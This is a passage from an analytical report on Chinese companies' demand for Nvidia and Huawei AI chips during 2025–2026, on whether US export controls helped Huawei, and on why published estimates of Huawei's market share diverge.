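However, four other sources in the same report attributed the strong demand for Nvidia chips to the limited supply from Huawei and Cambricon. If they were right, some companies may have chosen Nvidia because it could deliver. Limited supply does not fully explain why they ordered so few chips from Huawei, since a buyer can order a chip and wait for it. In October 2026 these three companies ordered millions of Nvidia cards that Nvidia had said it might not be able to supply, but they placed no comparable orders for the 910C in 2025.

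Alibaba and Tencent may have had a commercial reason to avoid Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing. All three buyers also had years of code written for CUDA. A preference based on existing code can fade once engineers have ported it, and the three companies ordered the 950PR the following spring, after Huawei had made its software more compatible.

The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. The chip had not changed, but competing chips had become much harder to get. It is not known how many of the cards went to the companies that had held back in 2025.

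### The RTX 6000D

Nvidia began shipping the RTX 6000D, also called the RTX Pro 6000D, to China in September 2025. Nvidia weakened this workstation card to meet US export rules, and its main AI use is inference. Two people familiar with purchasing decisions told Reuters that demand was lukewarm and that some major firms had decided not to order, according to CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). Investment banks had expected Nvidia to make 1.5 to 2 million of the cards by year's end, so TrendForce's *NVIDIA RTX6000D Reportedly Fails to Gain Traction in China, Stock Surplus Looms* (2025) warned of a large unsold stock.

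Reuters' sources thought the RTX 6000D was too expensive for its performance, but they were comparing it with other Nvidia products, so the weak demand did not mean that these companies had turned to Huawei. In tests the card was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US bars from China. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, grey-market traders sold the RTX 5090 for less than half the RTX 6000D's price of about 50,000 yuan. The companies were also waiting for Nvidia to resume H20 deliveries and hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, a much more powerful chip.

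Beijing then intervened before buyers' preferences were clear. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in the week shipments began, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Beijing had found Nvidia in breach of antitrust law only days earlier, according to Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025).

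Before the order, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards. This is consistent with Reuters' account of weak interest, because the planned output was more than a million. Low sales after the order don't indicate what companies wanted.

### Demand for the H200

Techzine's *ByteDance and Alibaba want Nvidia H200 chips after green light* reported that the two companies asked Nvidia about large orders after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, but waited for Beijing's permission. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026* reported that each company was interested in more than 200,000 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 400,000 H200s would cost $12 billion, equal to the revenue Huawei later forecast for all its AI chips in 2026.

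In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might soon be allowed some H200s, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. Digital Citizen's *China may allow limited NVIDIA H200 sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek* put the number under discussion at about 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested, which implies that requests still exceeded about 400,000. This total may not be independent of the earlier one, because the companies may have kept their original requests open.

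This demand shows that the companies wanted a much stronger chip than they could buy at home. It is less useful for comparing Nvidia with Huawei, because Huawei had nothing equivalent to sell. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to The Standard's *ByteDance Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light*. Officials held emergency meetings that December to ask the big technology companies how many H200s they needed. Liu reported in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* that China had no alternative to the chip.

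The numbers may also be distorted. Companies had reason to request more chips than they wanted if they expected officials to grant only part of the request, or fewer if they wanted to appear loyal to domestic suppliers. US and Chinese policy had both changed several times in 2025, which also gave companies reason to stockpile while sales were possible.

Beijing also considered limiting each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its existing and planned purchases of domestic accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*. It is unclear whether officials adopted this rule. If they did, even informally, some companies may have bought Ascend cards partly to qualify for Nvidia chips. A rise in Ascend orders would then be weaker evidence of what those companies thought of Huawei.

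### The October 2026 orders

On 20 October Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. The orders are worth nearly three times Huawei's $12 billion forecast. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that Nvidia can sell to China without the licence an H200 requires. Two people said Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards in total, while one said Nvidia could make at most 3 million in 2027 for all its customers worldwide.

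Nvidia told partners that they might receive 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. The cards could therefore replace hardly any Ascend sales in 2026.

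Bloomberg's sources later gave similar figures. They valued orders from all Chinese companies, about 6 million cards, at $70 billion and expected only 1% to arrive within four months, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). One large buyer projected total deliveries of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, about 12% of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* described an increase from $35 billion to $70 billion by comparing orders from three companies with those from all Chinese customers. Reuters had already reported a total above 6 million cards in October, so demand had probably changed little.

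The companies may prefer Nvidia, since they planned to use the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, the same job as the 950PR, and the two cards cost about the same. But the 950PR was scarce, so a company that ordered Nvidia's card in October may already have asked Huawei for as many 950PRs as it could get. The orders would be much stronger evidence of a preference if Huawei had had unsold 950PRs.

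Chinese companies' growing willingness to pay for cards like the RTX 6000D suggests that they were generally short of computing power by October 2026. 권 (2026) reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that the RTX 6000D performs about as well as the newer RTX PRO 5500, and that its price in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it. In 2025 companies thought 50,000 yuan was too much for this level of performance, but a year later they ordered millions of similar cards at 76,500 yuan. A preference for Nvidia cannot explain the change, because its software was an advantage in both years. By October 2026 the companies had also lost hope that Washington would soon allow a better chip.

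Other purchases fit this explanation. Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to make up for the AI chips they lacked, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Domestic AI chip production had doubled in 2026 but still fell short of demand. Renting also became harder. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners abroad, and that a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

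The orders are probably also padded. If the three companies expected Nvidia to fill only a tenth of each order and so asked for ten times what they needed, they needed about 300,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion. That is an extreme case, but some padding is likely because the orders are so large compared with known budgets. Tencent reportedly planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. If it ordered a third of the 3 million cards, they would cost 76.5 billion yuan, two and a half times that amount. Tencent could afford this, but it would spend most of a quarter's capital budget on one model of card.

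Only one order is on the public record. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, reportedly disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 cards. It warned investors that supply shortages and foreign technology controls might delay or reduce the delivery. At Reuters' price, the order is worth $228 million.

A shortage best explains the timing of the orders, and padding, or ordering more than needed, best explains much of their size. The companies' earlier reluctance to buy Huawei's 910C, when they could choose between suppliers, is stronger evidence of a lasting preference for Nvidia. Neither episode shows how they would choose between the newer 950PR and an Nvidia card in plentiful supply.

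### Whether export controls helped Huawei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that US export controls backfired by giving Huawei a market. He has said they cut Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Reuters quoted an Nvidia spokesperson as saying the rules were "leaving that massive market to our rapidly growing foreign competitors."

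The best evidence for Huang's argument is how Nvidia's Chinese customers behaved before and after it lost H20 sales. Chinese companies bought H20s in large numbers until Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, and ByteDance reportedly budgeted for Ascend chips only afterwards. Nvidia's overall revenue from China fell 63% in a year to about $3 billion a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Some US officials partly agreed with Huang, telling The Information that a complete ban on the H200 would probably speed up China's own chip development.

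Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have favoured Chinese chips anyway. China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for more domestic chips seven years before Washington first restricted AI processor sales to the whole country. Chinese regulators also told companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX 6000D, although US rules allowed Nvidia to sell it. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing justified this by claiming that Chinese chips were now just as capable. An Nvidia spokesperson criticised both China's import limits and US restrictions when Bloomberg asked about the October orders.

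But Beijing's preference had limited effect on its own. Private companies bought far more from Nvidia than from Huawei for ten years after the 2015 plan. Their buying changed only after the US interrupted supplies and Chinese officials put more pressure on them. The US controls may also have made Beijing more determined by proving that Washington could cut off the supply. Huawei's chairman Xu has said that customers choose Ascend partly for geopolitical reasons, which supports Huang's argument.

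Defenders of the controls have stronger evidence on Huawei's supply. CSET judges that the controls had already delayed the Ascend line by two years, and Epoch AI argues that they still limit the speed of each chip and the number Huawei can make. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

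Memory is an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have made several times as many Ascends in 2026 with unlimited memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026. It expects Huawei to make chips with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s that year, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

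Both sides can be partly right because controls on finished chips and controls on tools and memory have opposite effects on Huawei. Keeping Nvidia out sends customers to Huawei, while limiting Huawei's equipment and memory reduces how many customers it can serve. When Huawei already sells every chip it makes, extra customers mainly raise its prices. That still helps Huawei, since higher prices can pay for research and new users improve its software, but it can make few additional chips in the same year.

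If Washington let Nvidia sell freely, then on Huang's view private Chinese companies would return to Nvidia, as their H20 purchases suggest, and Huawei would have to cut its prices or rely on state-funded buyers. Defenders would expect Beijing to ration the imports and Huawei to sell nearly all its output regardless. Chinese companies would then have more total computing power and be no less interested in domestic chips.

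The H200 sales of 2026 were a limited test of these expectations. Beijing let in some of the chips after months of delay, and the price of Huawei's 950PR still rose, as the defenders would expect. But H200 sales peaked at only about 80,000 chips a quarter, too few to meet ByteDance's and Alibaba's requests, so Huawei never had to compete with an unlimited supply.

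## Surveys and estimates of market share

Published figures for Huawei's share of China's AI chip market in 2026 range from 28% to 60%. The firms that published them count different things, and the 60% figure seems to come from a misreading.

### The estimates and their methods

The research firm IDC counts the accelerator cards that each supplier ships in China, and Reuters saw two of its reports. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) gives the results for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

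TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, published its first estimate for 2026 in December 2025 (TrendForce, 2025). The South China Morning Post reported a second in June 2026, in Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). A third followed in August in TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which draws on checks with suppliers. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts shipments of high-end cards. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) gives an early account of the forecast by the brokerage Bernstein, which models the whole market. Morgan Stanley's forecast appeared in the Financial Times, which Mujtaba quotes in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Bloomberg Intelligence asked buyers about their budgets.

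| Firm | Published | Period | Share of what | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | April 2026 | 2025 | cards shipped | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| IDC | October 2026 | first half of 2026 | cards shipped | 28% | 47–66% | 34% |
| Bernstein | December 2025 | 2026 | AI chips, unit not given | about 50% | about 80% | 8% |
| TrendForce | December 2025 | 2026 | high-end AI chips | – | about 50% | nearly 30%, with AMD |
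| TrendForce | June 2026 | 2026 | AI servers | – | 79% | 21%, with all foreign suppliers |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | 2026 | high-end AI chips | – | nearly 90% | – |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | 2026 | high-end cards | over 50% | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley | by May 2026 | 2030 | $67 billion market | – | 86% | – |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | July 2026 | next 12 months | buyers' budgets | – | 46% | – |

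The range of 47–66% was calculated from individual companies' shares. The lower figure is the combined share of the five Chinese makers whose shares TechNode lists, and the upper figure is everything except Nvidia's 34%.

The firms' estimates differ even for 2025, which was already over, so forecasting errors cannot be the main reason for the disagreement. IDC gives Nvidia and AMD together 59% of that year's cards, while TrendForce, according to Deng, gives all foreign suppliers 34% of its AI servers. Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's share is 40% in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but 54% in TMTPost. The 54% is an older forecast that Neowin's *Nvidia may lose more market share in China if export restrictions persist* reported in 2025, so Bernstein probably lowered it later. Tom's Hardware also attributes a table of 2025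 shipments to TrendForce, but the table's main figures match IDC's, so it is probably not a separate count.

TrendForce's forecast for Chinese suppliers' market share rose from 50% in December to nearly 90% in August, but part of the rise probably reflects a change in which chips it counted. In December it expected the H200 and AMD's MI325 to take nearly 30%, which left about 20% of the market unassigned. Deng reports that chips designed by Chinese internet companies for their own use had 20% of the AI server market in 2025. If TrendForce left those chips out of the 50% in December and included them in August, its forecast for the Chinese share rose from about 70% to nearly 90%. Most of that increase would be share it had expected the H200 to take, since by August it considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain.

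### What IDC counted

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That figure is surprisingly high, because Nvidia had delivered no H200s there by May, when Jensen Huang said its share had fallen to zero. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

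Nvidia's licensed H200 sales up to late July were worth less than $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 chips at $30,000 each. At least 95% of the Nvidia cards in IDC's count must therefore have been something other than licensed H200s. Many were probably workstation and gaming cards, of which Chinese companies reportedly bought more than a million in a year. Smuggled chips may account for some of the rest.

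Nvidia's licensed sales help to explain why Bernstein's forecast of its share of the Chinese market, 8%, is so far below IDC's 34%. Nvidia sold China less than $3.3 billion of licensed chips between late April and late October. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion, so the licensed sales are under 7% of it. Bernstein's forecast looks about right for the revenue from licensed chips, though it was already public three days before President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

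IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei cards in the first half of 2025 and 812,000 in the whole year, which leaves fewer than 512,000 for the second half. Huawei's shipments of 572,000 cards in the first half of 2026 were therefore up by at least about 12% on the previous half-year. That growth may be much slower than the comparison with a year earlier suggests.

IDC's count can also be used to check the $12 billion forecast. If Huawei ships another 572,000 cards in the second half, its total for 2026 will be about 1.14 million, and it will need an average of $10,500, or 70,000 yuan, per card to reach $12 billion. That is between the prices of the 950PR and the 910C at the start of the year. However, the count may include cards that Huawei installed in its own cloud instead of selling them.

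Most of the cards shipped in the first half must have been older models, because Huawei didn't plan full shipments of the 950PR until the second half. The 910C had sold out by August, so Huawei probably needs the 950PR to keep shipments at the same level.

### Where the 50% and 60% shares come from

Mujtaba wrote on the technology site Wccftech that Huawei would have a 60% share of China's AI market by the end of 2026. But in the sentence he quotes, the Financial Times predicted "sales jumping by at least 60 per cent" and said Huawei would have the largest share, without giving a percentage. Mujtaba or an earlier writer seems to have mistaken the growth rate for a market share. The figure was still in use in September, when Hart (2026) put Huawei's share at roughly 60% in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*. None of the research firms in the table gives that estimate.

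The 50% share has better support. Bernstein forecast it in 2025, and DIGITIMES predicted "more than 50%" in April 2026. DIGITIMES may have meant half of Chinese-made cards, since every competitor it names is Chinese. It expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end cards in 2026. Half of that is about 1.06 million, close to the 1.14 million implied by IDC's half-year count. By that measure, Huawei already had about half in 2025, when it shipped 812,000 of the 1.65 million Chinese cards. Huawei's 812,000 cards were only a fifth of all cards in China.

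DIGITIMES also counts only high-end cards. Its forecast of 136% growth in 2026 implies that Chinese vendors shipped 900,000 of them in 2025. IDC's total for Chinese makers that year was almost twice as large, so DIGITIMES must leave out many of the weaker cards.

Huawei's share could also come out above half if only accelerators that are not GPUs (graphics processing units, the type that Nvidia makes) are counted. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports, citing IDC, that these accelerators outsold GPUs in the first half of 2026, with 1.016 million units. Huawei's Ascends would make up 56% of them.

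### Which market $12 billion is a share of

Huawei's forecast revenue of $12 billion would be 24% of a $50 billion market, which is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's figure for the business that US policy has given to Huawei. Huang has reason to choose a high number, and his figure probably describes what Chinese companies would spend if they could buy freely. Huawei's share would be 50% if the market were $24 billion and 60% if it were $20 billion.

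Bernstein's model gives a similar total. According to Aigazine, it projects that the market will grow from $37 billion in 2025 to $69 billion in 2027, and local production from $16 billion to $39 billion. At a steady growth rate, the 2026 values would be about $50 billion and $25 billion. Aigazine also reports that Bernstein expects Huawei to earn about $12 billion in 2026, which would be 24% of the whole market or 48% of local production. Bernstein's "half" may therefore refer to Chinese-made chips, but TMTPost lists Huawei's 50% alongside 12% for AMD and 8% for Nvidia, as if all three were shares of one market. Aigazine's summary is second-hand, and it is unclear whether Bernstein calculated the $12 billion figure itself or took it from the Financial Times.

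Morgan Stanley expects domestic suppliers to sell $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion is 57% of that, so a figure near 60% is defensible for sales by Chinese companies alone. For 2030 the bank expects Chinese suppliers to have 86% of a $67 billion market, or about $58 billion, which would require their sales to grow by 29% a year. If Huawei kept its 57% share of those sales, its AI chip revenue would be about $33 billion. But Bernstein expects the market to be slightly larger than $67 billion by 2027, so the two firms cannot be measuring the same market in the same way.

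### Computing power, smuggled chips and rented capacity

Huawei's share of cards can differ greatly from its share of computing power because some cards are much faster than others. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have accumulated about 4.4 million Chinese-made and legally imported cards since 2020, of which Huawei made 28%. Huawei's share is 51% when measured by computing power in H100-equivalents, mainly because the total includes 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which have little computing power.

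The table adds smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Chips included | Total, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made only | 904,000 | 78% |
| plus legal imports | 1,364,000 | 51% |
| plus smuggled chips | 1,816,000 | 39% |
| plus capacity rented abroad | 2,842,000 | 25% |

Huawei's output is the same in every row, but its share falls by two thirds. The last two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling in 2025 and renting with simulations that draw thousands of random values from plausible ranges. It raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents in response to news of one alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Huawei's share would be 16% at the upper ends of ChinaTalk's 90% ranges for smuggling and renting, and 32% at the lower ends. An estimate in a separate ChinaTalk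 article, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, was also about 2.8 million, which supports the total but not the division among sources.

These are shares of everything companies have accumulated, so they change slowly. IDC's count of new cards cannot be converted to computing power in the same way because it does not identify Nvidia's products. If Huawei's 572,000 cards matched the average speed of Epoch AI's mix for 2026, they would equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 would equal 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, and 2.3 million if they were all B300s. Huawei could thus have supplied anywhere from a seventh to three times as much new computing power as Nvidia, although neither extreme is realistic. Huawei's claim in September that it had passed Nvidia is wrong for cards shipped in the first half of the year, but it could be right for computing power or revenue.

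### The survey of 60 executives

On 7 July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence published a survey of 60 executives from Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Gao reports that the executives planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%. Many were also evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon, so Huawei would receive only part of the increase.

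Four in five executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget, but with 60 answers, random sampling alone could shift that result by 10 percentage points either way. The increase from 30% to 46% is probably too large to be chance, but it compares current spending with intended spending. Executives may also overstate their support for domestic suppliers because the government wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

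The survey provides little evidence about Huawei's largest customers. Unless Bloomberg Intelligence weighted the answers, a retailer with a budget of 10 million yuan counts as much as a software company with a budget of 1 billion yuan. The survey provides better evidence about the ordinary companies that Huawei will need as customers when its supply improves. In mid-2026, these companies still spent 70% of their accelerator budgets on foreign products.

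### Huawei and Nvidia worldwide

Huawei is much smaller than Nvidia outside China. DIGITIMES expects all Chinese vendors combined to have about 13% of the world market for high-end cloud accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates allow a direct comparison between Huawei and Nvidia.

| Measure for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
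| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100-equivalents | 1.15 million | about 21 million | about 5.5% |
| Revenue per quarter | $3 billion | $107.6 billion | 2.8% |

Huawei's bandwidth figure is calculated from Epoch AI's mix of Ascend models, and Nvidia's from a ratio that Epoch AI gives. Huawei's revenue figure is a quarter of the $12 billion forecast. Nvidia's is the data-centre revenue it reported in November for the quarter to late October. At that rate, Nvidia takes in $12 billion in about ten days.

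Huawei's chip count has risen from 18% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 25% in 2026. But Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has the computing power of 3.9 H100s and Huawei's only 0.6, so Huawei's chips provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

The revenue ratio would match the computing ratio only if both companies earned the same amount per unit of computing power. Chinese buyers pay Huawei more per unit for the chips themselves. At September's price, a 950PR costs about $23,600 per H100-equivalent, twice as much as a B300 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per chip. This difference alone would make Huawei's share of revenue larger than its share of computing power.

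Other differences understate Huawei's share. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes network equipment and complete systems, while Huawei's forecast probably covers only processors or cards. Nvidia's sales are also growing so fast that using its latest quarter lowers Huawei's percentage. Huawei's $3 billion is 3.4% of Nvidia's $89 billion in the previous quarter.

Epoch AI counts the chips Huawei makes, while the forecast covers the chips it sells within the year. At early 2026 prices, $12 billion would buy Ascend 950PRs and 910Cs with the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or 3% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would deliver the rest of Epoch AI's 880,000 H100 equivalents later or keep them for its own cloud.
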